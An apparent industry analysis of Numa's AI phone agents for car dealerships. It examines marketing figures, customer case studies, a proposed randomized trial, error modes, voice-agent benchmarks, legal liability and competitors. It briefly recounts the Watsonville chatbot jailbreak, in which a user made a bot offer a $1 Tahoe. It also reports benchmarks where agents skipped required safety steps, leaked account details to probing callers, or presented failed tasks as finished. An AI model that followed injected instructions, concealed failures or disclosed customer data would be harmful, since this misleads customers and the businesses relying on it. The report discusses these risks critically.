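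| Time to reply | nearly 23 hours to 13 minutes | August 2026 | Numa |
| Time to reply, GM stores | 23 hours to 24 minutes | November 2026 | Popa |
| Time to reply | 23 hours to under 10 minutes | home page, late 2026 | Numa |
| Booking rate | 85% | April 2026 | Digital Dealer |
| Booking rate | over 80% | home page, late 2026 | Numa |
| Heat cases | 54% "automatically resolved" | April 2026 | Digital Dealer |
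| Heat cases | 70% "resolved" | home page, late 2026 | Numa |

The reply times could all be correct if they cover different stores and months. But the 13 minutes in the FordDirect announcement matches the figure Numa gave in 2024, when it had less than half as many customers, so it may well be an old measurement. The claim that Numa raises repair-order dollars per advisor by "over 35%" also hasn't changed since the Series B.

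The 23 hours needs more explanation than the 13 minutes. It is an average, which a few forgotten messages can raise a lot. If nine customers in ten heard back within half an hour and the tenth waited ten days, the average would be over 24 hours. For sales leads, Numa's GM page gives the median, which a few extreme cases hardly affect, and reports a drop from 32 minutes to 1.9. It would also help to know what counts as a reply, because an automatic text sent seconds after a missed call would shorten the average even if the customer then waited all afternoon for an answer.

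An 85% booking rate can't cover everyone who calls, since so many callers already have a car in the workshop. The figure may be the share of callers who asked for an appointment and got one. Zumbrota Ford, a Minnesota store in one of Numa's case studies, reports that its "booking percentage" rose from 12% to almost 45%. That is still far below 85%, so the store and Numa are probably calculating their rates from different groups of callers. For sales calls, Numa says 62.6% of "qualified" conversations end in an appointment, but it doesn't explain what makes a conversation qualified.

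The figures for heat cases are even harder to interpret. A manager is supposed to step in when LiveCSI flags an unhappy customer, so it's unclear how the software could resolve 54% of cases "automatically". Perhaps it closes a case when the customer's later messages sound calmer. The home page gives 70% as both the share of heat cases resolved and the "retention" of the customers involved, while the GM page gives 86% as the share of flagged customers who return for service within six months. The 86% is less impressive given Cox's average of 2.4 service visits a year, because at that rate most customers would need a visit within six months anyway. To judge whether the manager's call helped, one would need the return rate for equally unhappy customers whom no manager called.

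Numa claims in the FordDirect release and on its fact sheet to have handled more than 1 billion calls, which is plainly an error. That would be about 770,000 calls for each of the 1,300 dealerships it had at the time, or more than 2,000 a day at each one for a year. The figure probably includes texts and chats, because Numa reports over 150 million calls, and over 1 billion calls, texts and chats combined, on its page for Operator.

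Even 150 million is a steep rise from the 20 million calls Numa had answered by January 2025. Averaged over the stores Numa had between the two counts, the increase is roughly 65,000 calls per store per year, about four times the 16,500 its AI handled at the average store in 2024. Some of the growth may be real, because Operator can answer every call a store receives. Some may also come from counting calls that employees answered and the software only recorded.

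Numa makes its strongest claim on its page for Ford dealers, which lists $1.2 million of "added profit per rooftop, per year" and labels the same number "revenue recaptured". In a service department, profit is about half of revenue. The figure is suspiciously close to the $1.17 million that a store at the 75th percentile supposedly loses to missed calls. If it comes from there, Numa has assumed that its software recovers every missed call at a store with unusually many of them, and has counted the revenue as profit.

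The same page claims an average rise of 25% in CSI. That figure must measure something other than the scores stores have published, which started too high to rise by 25%. Zumbrota Ford went from 4.7 to 4.88, presumably out of 5, a rise of 4%. Another Numa customer went from 919 to 929, presumably out of 1,000, a rise of 1%. Most dealerships already score near the top of these scales, and a small rise can matter to a store whose bonus depends on beating the average.

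### What individual dealers report

Numa's customers sound sincere, and several say they are relieved to no longer start the day with a pile of voicemails. Their numbers show what changed after they bought the software, but not how much of the change Numa caused. Measuring that would require a control group of similar stores or callers that didn't get the software over the same period.

Willis Auto Campus in Iowa is the most detailed case. In the April 2026 announcement, chief operating officer Matt Sokolowski said that only two of the group's nine brands were above the national average for service CSI before Numa, and seven were above it by the end of the year. But in Numa's *Willis Automotive transforms communication and delivers its best CSI year*, Ryan Carlstedt, who runs service for the group, remembers "four or five, maybe" in 2024 and seven or eight in 2025. The gain could therefore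 be anywhere from two to five brands. Sokolowski may have been thinking of a low point during the year.

Counting the brands above average also hides how far each one moved. A brand that rises from just below the average to just above it counts as a success, while one that improves greatly but stays below average doesn't count.

Carlstedt's better evidence is customers' survey comments. He says complaints about communication disappeared, and that customers now complain about the car or the price. That fits what Numa is supposed to do, but it is one manager's reading of the comments. The group also ran a staff campaign that year, called "Make Work Fun Again", which could also have contributed.

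He can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes. Labour sales on customer-paid repairs grew 8% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, which he attributes to "AI and other things", including video inspections. Some of that growth was probably industry-wide, since service and parts sales at all US franchised dealerships rose about 5% in 2025, according to NADA. At Willis, Numa's software sends callers to the online scheduler or starts a text conversation after hours or when nobody can pick up, so the results there don't test an AI that books repairs by voice.

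The boldest quotation on Numa's home page comes from Bill Camastro, general manager of Gold Coast Cadillac in New Jersey. He says the service department now runs on Numa's agents and that "we've seen a 40% increase in profits". The quotation is undated, and he doesn't give a starting figure or say whether he means the department's profits or the store's. When Numa had about 600 customers, WardsAuto profiled the store. Camastro told WardsAuto that more than 40% of appointments were booked online, compared with the 8–10% he considers exceptional in the industry, and that he wanted to make his existing staff more capable instead of cutting jobs. The profile doesn't include a profit figure.

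Car Dealership Guy's *Why Gold Coast Cadillac bets on the customer relationship* (2026) reports that Camastro has also been pushing service, used cars and customer retention, because Cadillac is dropping three petrol models that he estimates make up about a quarter of its volume. Every buyer gets a letter with Camastro's personal mobile number and a list of benefits, which the salesperson goes through on the spot. If profits rose 40%, Numa and the letters may both have contributed.

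Tacoma CDJR, which sells Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles, reports that its customer satisfaction index (CSI) rose 20 points, its appointments rose 12%, and it replies within 15 minutes on average. Numa's *Tacoma CDJR elevates employee performance and boosts CSI* doesn't give the dates or the earlier scores. It compares the 15 minutes with an "industry average of 22 hours", so it's unclear how fast the store replied before. The software also "captured" 71% of missed calls, though a captured call doesn't necessarily become a booking.

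A 12% gain would give a store with 200 appointments a week 24 more, the same number as in Ruff's example. But service director Eric Frost also stresses that Numa gave his advisors one inbox with current information. They had been texting customers from their personal phones, with a tool that showed DMS records late. A good texting system without any AI might have produced part of the gain.

The most useful customer report is less flattering to Numa. In *AI for Dealerships*, Lauture (2024), the Nissan service manager at ForAnyAuto Group, described the results about ten weeks after the group's Nissan and Mazda service departments replaced an outsourced call centre with Numa. The call centre had rescued 88% of missed calls and voicemails, while Numa rescued 73.4%. But the call centre cost $8,600 a month and switching to Numa saved $6,880 of that, so Lauture judged the higher rescue rate not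 worth the price. The CSI score still rose from 919 to 929, and the time customers spent on hold fell from 3:45 to 1:12 minutes (a drop of 68%, rounded up to 75% in the presentation).

This is still a before-and-after comparison, and the software has changed a lot since 2024. But it compares Numa with people doing the same job, which is a harder test than the comparison with voicemail in most of the other cases. Almost anything that answers the phone should beat voicemail. At this store, Numa did the job worse than people did but cost much less.

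Dealers tend to look for help after a bad stretch, and a store with unusually poor scores will often improve somewhat whatever it buys, because part of the bad stretch was bad luck. Numa also chooses its case studies from more than 1,500 customers and is unlikely to pick a store where nothing improved.

### How callers react to an AI

Several years before using Numa, Willis tried an AI phone system at its Nissan store and cancelled it. Carlstedt recalls many transcripts in which the customer asked for a human. More recently, at a 20 Group, a regular meeting where dealers compare results, he heard a recording from another Numa customer. The caller gave short, annoyed answers at first, relaxed when the software correctly repeated her list of jobs, and thanked it at the end. The technology has clearly improved, though the call may not be typical, since dealers pick good ones to play to colleagues.

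Calls with Numa's AI grew 16% longer between 2022 and 2024, which the company also takes as a sign that customers are more comfortable with it. They may be, but calls also get longer when the software can do more or when it needs several attempts to understand the caller.

In Cox's survey, 16% of consumers said they had used an AI website or tool to research their last service provider. These people chose to use AI, so we can't infer much from them about customers who call their dealership and find themselves talking to an AI.

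Experiments in other industries are more informative. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from a voice bot or an employee. Bots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. These bots were much cruder than today's agents, and people are warier of a machine that calls to sell them something than of one that answers when they want an appointment. Even so, a dealer should find out how many callers hang up after learning they are talking to an AI.

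In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a modern AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers and were 18% more likely to start the job. Of those who could choose, 78% chose the AI. A structured interview is at least as hard a phone conversation as booking a brake repair, though job applicants have more reason to be patient than drivers with broken cars.

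The closest evidence on tools that draft messages for advisors is *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare employees who had it with those who did not have it yet. The assistant suggested replies, and employees decided what to send. Employees with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The less experienced ones gained the most, while the best became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. A new service advisor would probably benefit more from Numa's drafts than an experienced one.

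These studies make it quite plausible that a good voice agent can book a repair about as well as an average employee. But a dealer can't use them to work out how many of the store's missed callers would have come in anyway.

### A trial that would settle it

A dealership could find out by randomly assigning the phone numbers that call its service department to three groups. Calls from the first group would ring for the staff and go to voicemail if nobody answered. Calls from the second would also ring for the staff, but the AI agent would pick up if nobody answered. The agent would answer first for the third group. Comparing the first two groups would show what the agent adds as a backup, and the third would show how it compares with the staff. Assigning phone numbers rather than individual calls would keep customers who call again in the same group.

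The trial should use the dealer management system to count completed repair orders and gross profit per caller over the 60 days after the call. Counting booked appointments would overstate the agent's effect, because it would include no-shows and customers who would have come in anyway. If the trial counts completed visits, the customers who would have come in anyway appear in both the agent and voicemail groups and cancel out.

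The trial wouldn't take very long. Suppose 25% of callers in the voicemail group bring in their car. The better column of the table above implies about two more visits per hundred calls with the agent as backup. The trial would need about 7,700 callers in each of the voicemail and backup groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 27%, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Ten stores with 400 service calls a week each would reach that number in about four weeks, or six if they run all three groups, and somewhat longer because some people call more than once. The lower column implies only one more visit per hundred calls, and detecting that takes about four times as many callers.

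Randomly assigning calls within a store can bias the comparison in either direction. If the agent takes half of the calls, the staff have more time for the other half, so the comparison group does better than it would have without any AI and the software's benefit is understated. In a full workshop the benefit may be overstated, because the agent may book a slot that somebody in the comparison group would have wanted later that day. A large dealer group could avoid both errors by switching on the software one store at a time in random order and comparing whole stores. Fox Motors, a Numa customer, has installed it in 40 stores.

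Ruff advises dealers not to run AI and the old process side by side for more than 30 days, because doing so confuses staff and customers. A trial with two groups at ten stores would just about fit within that limit. Numa could run it more cheaply than anyone else because it already connects to the phones, schedulers and repair records of more than 1,500 dealerships. A good result would persuade a sceptical dealer more than another case study would.

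## What mistakes can the agents make, and who is responsible for them?

A trial that counts completed repairs would show whether the agents bring in business, but it would miss many of their mistakes. A customer who hears the wrong price on the phone may still bring in her car and then argue with the advisor at the counter. Other mistakes are harder to manage because they stay hidden and nobody complains about them.

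### From the phone call to the warranty claim

Suppose the woman with the squealing brakes calls and the agent mishears her. If it books Tuesday instead of Thursday, she will probably catch the error in the confirmation. If it gets one digit of her phone number wrong, the confirmation goes to a stranger. If it gets her name wrong, it may open a second customer record without her repair history, and she has no way to tell. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five voice systems over simulated phone lines. The systems misheard about one in six of the details callers gave to identify themselves, and the best had an error rate of 10.4%. Numa partly avoids this problem by matching the caller's number to a customer record, but that doesn't help when she calls from her office.

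The agent may also tell a customer she has an appointment when the scheduler has no record of one. She finds out when she arrives, and the store may never learn why she thought she had a booking. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) reports that in live calls between people and voice models, some conversations sounded finished even though the last step had failed. The model people most liked talking to completed only 74.6% of its tasks, so a dealer can learn little from a pleasant demonstration call about whether bookings go through.

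Ruff warns that the agent will give customers the wrong repair status if the technician hasn't updated the DMS. If the technician finishes the brakes at two o'clock but leaves the job open until the end of the shift, the agent tells the customer to keep waiting, and she never learns that her car was ready. If the technician closes the job before the test drive, the agent tells her the car is ready, and she arrives while it is still on the lift.

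Language models sometimes fill a gap in their information with a plausible answer. An agent without a price list might tell a caller that new brake pads cost $189, and she will notice the mistake if the bill is $420. If the quote is too high, she might call another garage without learning it was wrong, and the dealership would see only that she didn't book.

The most dangerous mistake can occur on a call that seems to have gone well. If a customer says her brake pedal sinks to the floor and the agent books her in for next Thursday, the transcript shows a polite call and a confirmed appointment, but she may not know that she should stop driving. An agent that misses an open recall can also leave her with a dangerous car or a bill for a repair the carmaker would have paid for. Ruff writes that the software can send recall notices based on a car's identification number, but this won't help if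 the dealer management system (DMS) has the wrong number or the recall data is out of date.

Ruff names three bad handoffs: a dropped call, a transfer to the wrong department and a stock promise that someone will be in touch. Customers notice the first two immediately, but the third can go unnoticed for a day because the customer is expecting a call that nobody has been assigned to make. Agents can also hand off requests they should keep. *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark for text agents, found that they often passed customers to a person when the rules required them to handle the request themselves. The customer is probably happy with that, but the advisor loses some of the time the software was supposed to save.

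An error in a warranty claim, which the customer never sees, can leave the dealership owing the carmaker money. Suppose a technician writes "pads worn, replaced" and the software drafts a claim for a defective brake caliper, because claims for this repair usually list one. The carmaker may pay the claim, then audit the dealership months later and take the money back. If the software made the same error in 200 claims averaging $551 each, the dealership would owe $110,200.

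The dealer usually pays for these mistakes first and can recover the money from Numa only if their contract or the law allows it.

| Mistake | Who bears the cost | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard detail | Customer and dealer | The agent reads the details back before booking |
| Booking that doesn't exist | Customer and dealer | The agent confirms only after the scheduler returns an appointment number |
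| Wrong repair status | Customer and dealer | An advisor approves each "ready" message |
| Invented price or promise | Dealer | The agent quotes only from an approved list and otherwise transfers the call |
| Missed danger or recall | Customer, then dealer; the carmaker pays for the recall repair | Certain phrases send the call to a person, and every booking triggers a recall check |
| Failed handoff | Dealer | Each callback has a named employee and a deadline |
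| Faulty warranty claim | Dealer, or the carmaker if no audit finds it | An employee compares each claim with the technician's notes |

### How often do similar agents fail?

Numa hasn't published its agents' error rates, so the best available evidence comes from tests of other agents. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* describes the test most like service-desk work. Paid participants talk to two unnamed voice models and try to complete the same task with each. In one task, they ask for a dental check-up on Tuesday at 9:30 or, if that slot is taken, on the earliest free morning. The model has to look up the patient, check the calendar and book the appointment, and it succeeds only if the final booking is correct.

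In mid-November 2026, the best model on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, Grok Voice 3.0, succeeded in 94.8% of such calls. At that rate, a store that books 200 appointments a week by phone would get about ten of them wrong. The success rate may be lower with real customers, because the participants follow a script and their calls don't count if they stray from it. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) says this family of models already handles conversations at Tesla.

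Calls with several requests are harder. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models from late 2025 and early 2026 on 278 tasks, such as returning goods, changing flights and sorting out phone plans. The calls used simulated callers and included street noise, accents, coughs and interruptions. After each call, the company's database was compared with the correct result. The voice models completed 26–38% of the tasks, while a text model completed 85%.

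Those scores are already out of date. *τ-voice*, from Sierra, the company behind the test, shows the best voice score rising from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% for one released in April 2026. By mid-November, the leader on Artificial Analysis was Phonic 1, at 79.9%. The improvement since April may be larger than it looks, because Artificial Analysis gives only 52.1% to what appears to be the same April model.

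An AI agent's score in one type of business is a poor predictor of its score in another. In Bhosale and colleagues' test, the same OpenAI model completed 20% of the banking tasks and 67% of the travel tasks. No system averaged more than 49% across the six settings, although most of the tasks were deliberately difficult. The callers had already failed to solve their problem through self-service, and the agent wasn't allowed to transfer them to a person. Numa's agents can transfer difficult calls to a person, which should prevent some of these failures.

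Agents also skip steps when a caller is impatient. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) ran 3,300 simulated calls to a fictional bank's card line through eleven voice systems, which completed between 43% and 71% of them. The bank's rules required the agent to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. When callers demanded a replacement without the freeze, the agents followed the rule in only one of 33 calls. Six of the systems used an older language model, gpt-4.1-mini, so systems with newer models may do better. At a dealership, an agent could fail to ask how the brake pedal feels when a driver just wants the first free slot.

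Skipped steps are easy to miss when the result looks right. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 120 text-based tasks in regulated businesses such as banking and insurance. The models reached the right result in 69% of runs, but only 14% of all runs also followed the required procedure. The grading was strict, since a single missed requirement failed the run. These results matter more for Numa's marketing calls and warranty paperwork than for booking a brake repair, which involves fewer legal steps than disputing a bank charge. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* is also relevant to the paperwork, because it requires text agents to find the right rule in a large, loosely organized set of documents. The best score is 51.3%.

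Most of these tests treat the company's database as correct, so an agent that accurately reads out an out-of-date repair status would pass even though the customer would get the wrong answer. A dealership has to measure that error itself by comparing what the agent told callers with the actual repair status of their cars at the time.

### Does a promise by the software bind the dealer?

In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a software entrepreneur, found a ChatGPT-based chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership. He told it to agree with anything the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, and the chatbot agreed. Screenshots spread quickly and the dealership took the chatbot down. Bakke didn't get the car, and the exchange never led to a court case.

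Newer agents resist this kind of trick much better. In Meyer and colleagues' test, they passed 32 of 33 calls in which the caller tried to plant new instructions. The bigger risk for a dealer is now a wrong answer to an honest customer. Such an answer is harder to disown, because a customer can reasonably rely on a quote of $189 for brake pads, while a court would hardly believe that Bakke took the $1 offer seriously.

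The best-known ruling on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a British Columbia tribunal that handles small claims. The airline's chatbot had told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, including American ones, but its reasoning would fit a dealership well because customers can't know which of a store's answers to double-check.

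American law can also hold a dealer responsible for what its AI agent tells customers. The federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allow a business to form a contract through software acting on its behalf. A dealer risks a claim for deceptive practices if the agent misleads customers about a price. In Utah, a business can't defend itself against consumer-protection charges by blaming generative AI for the statement at issue.

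The dealer therefore bears most of this risk, even when Numa's software makes the mistake. The simplest protection is to limit what the agent may promise. It could book a brake inspection at the store's fixed price but leave the repair estimate to an advisor and any trade-in offer to a salesperson. Ruff would also leave repair authorizations to people.

### Consent to AI calls, and telling customers about the AI

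The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024 the US telecoms regulator, the FCC, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under this law. JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* explains that a business making such a call therefore has to identify itself and, unless there is an emergency or an exemption, have the customer's prior consent. The FCC's rules generally require written consent for marketing calls.

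These rules cover calls that a business makes, so they don't stop Numa's agents from answering the phone. They matter when Opportunities, Numa's outbound product, calls a customer about a repair she turned down. Having her number on an old repair order doesn't show that she agreed to marketing calls from an AI. The law allows damages of $500 per call and up to $1,500 for deliberate violations, so 2,000 calls without consent could cost $1 million. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA, so a judge could decide that an AI voice isn't "artificial" under the law, but a dealer would be unwise to count on that.

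The dealership is the obvious defendant in a lawsuit over automated calls, and a vendor that helps decide whom to call may be one too. Before a campaign, the dealership should check each number for recorded consent and for earlier requests to stop. Orrick's *FCC extends robocall consent revocation rule waiver to January 2027* (2026) describes a rule, delayed by the FCC until 31 January 2027, under which a customer who opts out of one kind of automated call or text from a business opts out of all of them. After that date, a customer who replies "stop" to an offer of a coolant flush might also stop getting automated texts about her car.

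State laws on disclosing AI differ. Maine's 2025 law requires businesses to tell consumers they aren't dealing with a human if the software could mislead a reasonable person, whether in speech or text. Utah requires businesses to answer honestly when a customer clearly asks whether she is talking to an AI. California's older bot law covers online sales conversations, so it applies more naturally to a dealership's web chat than to its phone line. The FCC has also proposed requiring disclosure during AI-generated calls. *APA Comments*, from the privacy group EPIC, supported this but noted that many AI calls deliver simple messages, such as the time of a medical appointment, and that the risk depends on the type of call.

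Numa advertises a voice that "sounds like someone who works at your dealership". In its written demonstration, the agent answers, "Thanks for calling Acme Chevrolet. How can I help?" and mentions neither AI nor recording, though stores may well add both disclosures. In its dental test, Artificial Analysis tells models to stay in role even if the caller asks whether they are an AI. That instruction is harmless with paid testers but could break Utah's law at a dealership. The dealer should have the agent identify itself as an AI in its greeting in every state, even if some callers hang up. This is simpler than keeping a different script for each state, and it keeps the store from deceiving its customers.

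### Lawsuits over AI that listens to calls

Federal law generally allows people to record a call if one participant consents. California and about ten other states require everyone's consent, at least for confidential conversations. The California Invasion of Privacy Act allows damages of $5,000 per violation, which makes it attractive for class actions. Most of the recent suits involve an outside company whose AI records or analyses calls for a business, and Numa does both.

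Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) describes the closest case, a suit against ConverseNow, whose AI answers restaurants' phones. Eliza Taylor alleged that ConverseNow intercepted and recorded her call to Domino's. In August 2025 a federal court in California refused to dismiss the case. Privacy World's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) explains that the court treated ConverseNow as a third party to the call because Taylor alleged that the company could and did use callers' data "to improve its own product".

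Numa could face the same argument, since it says it trained its voice AI on real service conversations. It could reply that the callers consented, or that it used the recordings only on the dealerships' behalf. In the ConverseNow case, the court decided only that Taylor's claims were strong enough to proceed, not that the company had broken the law.

Newer suits challenge other parts of the technology. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) describes a July 2026 complaint against SoundHound, whose AI takes restaurant orders by phone. The plaintiff says her call reached SoundHound's servers before she heard any human greeting. Numa's Operator works similarly at stores that let it answer every call. Holland & Knight (2026) reports a ruling that undisclosed AI analysis of a conversation, including its emotional tone, was enough to support an eavesdropping claim at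 an early stage of the case. Numa's LiveCSI looks for frustrated customers in much the same way.

Defendants have won some of these cases. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim against the phone company RingCentral and the dental group Heartland Dental, though that suit relied only on federal law. Bloomberg Law's *AutoNation Facing Intercepted Customer Call Wiretap Suit* (2025) covers two Californians who sued the car dealer group AutoNation, but not Invoca, over Invoca's call-analysis software. The court dismissed the case in June 2026 because it lacked jurisdiction over AutoNation, according to Bloomberg Law's *AutoNation Wins Bid to Dismiss Customer Call AI Wiretap Lawsuit* (2026). Numa is headquartered in Oakland, so it could hardly use that defence in California.

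A dealership outside California may still face claims from Californians. Estrada and Nguyen, in *Litigation Alert*, describe a New Jersey dealer that received notice of a class action on their behalf over its website's chat tool. A web search found no lawsuit or complaint against Numa itself.

The usual notice that "this call may be recorded for quality purposes" may not be enough. Fisher Phillips' *AI Call Monitoring Lawsuits Are Heating Up* describes a suit over software from Cresta in which the caller admits hearing such a notice but says nobody told her that an outside company's AI would get the call and use it for other purposes. A safer greeting would mention the recording, the AI and the outside company before the agent asks its first question. Saladrigas and colleagues go further and recommend getting express consent from everyone before AI processing begins. They also advise businesses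 to check the liability terms in the vendor's contract, because the vendor may have agreed to cover the business's losses or may have capped its own liability. A dealer could also ask Numa not to train on its customers' calls.

### Customer records, and the rules in Canada

Dealers that arrange loans or leases count as financial institutions under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Safeguards Rule. They must have a written security programme, choose vendors that can protect customer information, put security requirements in the contract and reassess the vendors periodically. If someone obtains the unencrypted information of 500 or more consumers without authorization, the dealership generally has to notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering it. The dealership can't pass these duties to Numa, although Numa may owe it compensation for a breach. The rule protects financial customers' information,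 so it may not cover a driver who has only come in for an oil change.

An agent can leak a customer's information without being hacked. In the bank test by Meyer and colleagues, agents passed only 11 of 33 calls in which the caller tried to get the name or address on an account. Some agents refused the request but revealed details that would help the caller pass the identity check on the next attempt. Numa's agent recognizes customers by phone number, but callers can fake a number, and an abusive former partner may use the same number as the customer. The agent should therefore ask for other proof of identity before it reveals where a car is or when its owner will collect it.

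Canadian dealerships face similar duties under different laws. Federal privacy law generally requires a business to tell callers that it is recording them and why. Quebec also requires a privacy assessment before a business sends personal information outside the province, which could apply to recordings on an American vendor's servers. Marketing texts need consent, but a customer who paid for a repair in the past two years has usually given implied consent. An automated marketing call with a synthesized voice needs express consent. A Canadian dealership could therefore text a customer who paid for a brake repair last year to offer a coolant flush, but it might break the law by having an AI call the customer with the same offer.

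## Who competes with Numa, and who controls its access to dealerships?

A dealer who accepts these legal risks can buy a similar agent from several other companies. Some are startups, and others sold messaging software to dealerships before they sold AI. Companies that sell dealer management systems (DMSs) could hurt Numa most, because Numa's agents depend on the records in those systems and the DMS companies can offer their own agents.

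### Startups with the same pitch

Flai's history shows how easy it is to enter this market. In *Flai*, a profile on the website of Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that backed the company, the founders write that Ari Polakof had the idea while waiting on hold for 30 minutes to book a car service. They visited ten dealerships that weekend and signed their first customer a few days later. The profile lists 2025 as the company's founding year and 12 employees. Numa has about 160 employees, according to Grigera Naón.

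Flai's agents answer calls, book test drives and repairs, and contact customers about recalls. The company says missed after-hours calls cost the average dealership $1 million a year, which is close to Numa's estimate of $1.17 million. Flai gives the share of leads that arrive after hours as 56% in one place and 60% in another. The head of FordDirect, which approved Numa in August 2026, says it is nearly 40%. Flai reportedly raised $27 million in October 2026, but its Y Combinator profile lists no funding figure.

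Numa sued Flai for patent infringement in Delaware on 22 July, under its legal name, NumberAI, Inc., according to *NumberAI, Inc. v. Flai Technologies Inc* (2026), a page from the patent research firm GreyB. Five weeks earlier, it had sued Dream Lab AI over the same two patents, according to GreyB's *NumberAI, Inc. v. Dream Lab AI, Inc* (2026). If Numa wins, it could collect damages and perhaps force its competitors to pay for a licence. But companies accused of infringement often argue that the patents are invalid, so Numa also risks losing them. If Flai did raise $27 million in October, the lawsuit didn't deter its investors.

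STELLA Automotive AI handles incoming calls, books service visits and follows up with sales leads. Zulovich (2026), in *STELLA Automotive AI gains $22.1M in Series B financing*, reports that part of its August round was convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. STELLA had already received that money, so the round brought in less than $22.1 million in new cash.

Mia Labs raised $20 million around January 2026, bringing its total funding to $29 million. It had more than 350 franchised dealerships as customers, according to Auto Remarketing's *Mia Labs gets $20 million boost for its AI conversational platform*. Numa has raised about three times as much in total and has about four times as many stores. Yossi Levi of Car Dealership Guy, a trade outlet that also covers Numa, is an investor in Mia, which gives the outlet a potential conflict of interest when it writes about either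 company.

Mia reports 130,000 appointments from 1 million conversations, or 13%. Popa gives Numa's figures as 4 million appointments from 1 billion conversations, or 0.4%. Mia's agent almost certainly isn't thirty times better at booking, so the two companies must define a conversation differently, and dealers can't use these totals to compare the products.

Toma may already have left the market. *Investing in Toma* (Amble, Moore and Zhou, 2025) announced in June 2025 that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had led the company's Series A, but didn't give the amount. Toma's agents booked repairs and test drives and took orders for parts. By November 2025 they had automated more than 1 million calls, according to *A New Chapter for Toma After Automating 1 Million Dealership Calls* (Chris, 2025). But Toma's *Privacy policy* (2026), last updated on 22 October 2026, describes Toma as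 "the job board for agents", a service where people request work or apply to do it. Toma may still sell to dealerships as well, but a dealer should ask before signing a contract.

### Podium and Impel

Podium sells an "AI Employee" named Jerry that answers sales leads and books appointments. Auto Remarketing's *FordDirect adds Podium’s AI Employee to its platform for Ford, Lincoln dealers* puts the number of dealers using Podium's AI at 1,800, more than Numa's latest count. Podium doesn't define "dealer," and its count may include independent used-car lots. Still, Numa can't safely claim to be the largest company in this business. Podium also reports a 30% improvement in the share of leads that end in a sale but, like Numa with most of its results, provides little detail.

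Ford dealers in a pilot of Impel's software reported 65% more showroom appointments from incoming leads and an average of 132 additional repair orders per dealer per month, according to Auto Remarketing's *Impel integrates its conversational AI technology into FordDirect platform*. The average US dealership writes about 1,350 repair orders a month, so Impel is claiming an increase of nearly 10%. The 132 additional orders are about four times the better estimate for Numa's software in the worked example above, which was about 33 additional visits a month. Impel's software may have done more than answer missed calls, but the companies didn't describe a comparison group.

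| Company | Main work for dealerships | Dealerships | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numa | Calls, texts, service bookings, sales leads, workshop software | over 1,500 | $96 million in total |
| Flai | Calls, texts, emails, recall campaigns | not given | $27 million in October 2026, unconfirmed |
| STELLA | Calls, service bookings, sales leads | not given | $22.1 million in August 2026, partly converted loans |
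| Mia Labs | Calls and messages for several departments | over 350 | $29 million in total |
| Toma | Calls, bookings, parts orders | not given | Series A in June 2025, amount not given |
| Podium | Sales leads, messages, bookings | 1,800 | not given |
| Impel | Sales and service conversations | not given | not given |

### Why Numa needs the DMS companies

Without access to a store's DMS, Numa's agent could still take a message, but it would have to ask callers who they are and couldn't check on their repairs. In its August 2026 announcement with FordDirect, Numa listed eight systems it works with, including the DMSs of CDK, Reynolds and Reynolds, and Tekion.

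The companies behind those systems can compete with Numa while controlling a connection it needs. Tekion already does. In June 2026, three months after Numa announced that it could book through Tekion's DMS, Tekion added agents for salespeople, finance managers and accounts payable, along with T1 Pro, which coordinates the agents (Zulovich, 2026, *Tekion deploys 4 new additions to agentic AI suite*). It already had Scheduler AI, Technician AI and Service AI. A dealership on Tekion can therefore buy an agent from the company that already holds its repair orders.

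CDK and Reynolds also hold their customers' records and have sales staff who know the stores. Cox Automotive owns both the Dealertrack DMS and Xtime, the scheduler Numa uses to book many appointments. Even if a DMS company never builds a good phone agent, it can charge Numa more for access or give its own products a better connection.

Access usually requires permission from both the dealer and the DMS company. Seyfarth, a law firm, explains that dealers license the software under contracts that typically forbid them to give outside companies access without the DMS company's approval. A vendor such as Numa can connect through the DMS company's own programme or through an integrator, a business that collects the data and converts it for use in other software. The integrator also needs permission.

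Vendors generally pay for this access, but Numa hasn't disclosed what it pays or how long its agreements last. One store paid Numa roughly $1,720 a month in 2024. At that price, a hypothetical monthly fee of $200 per store would take 12% of the revenue. Each fee increase is a concern for a company that pays for many small connections.

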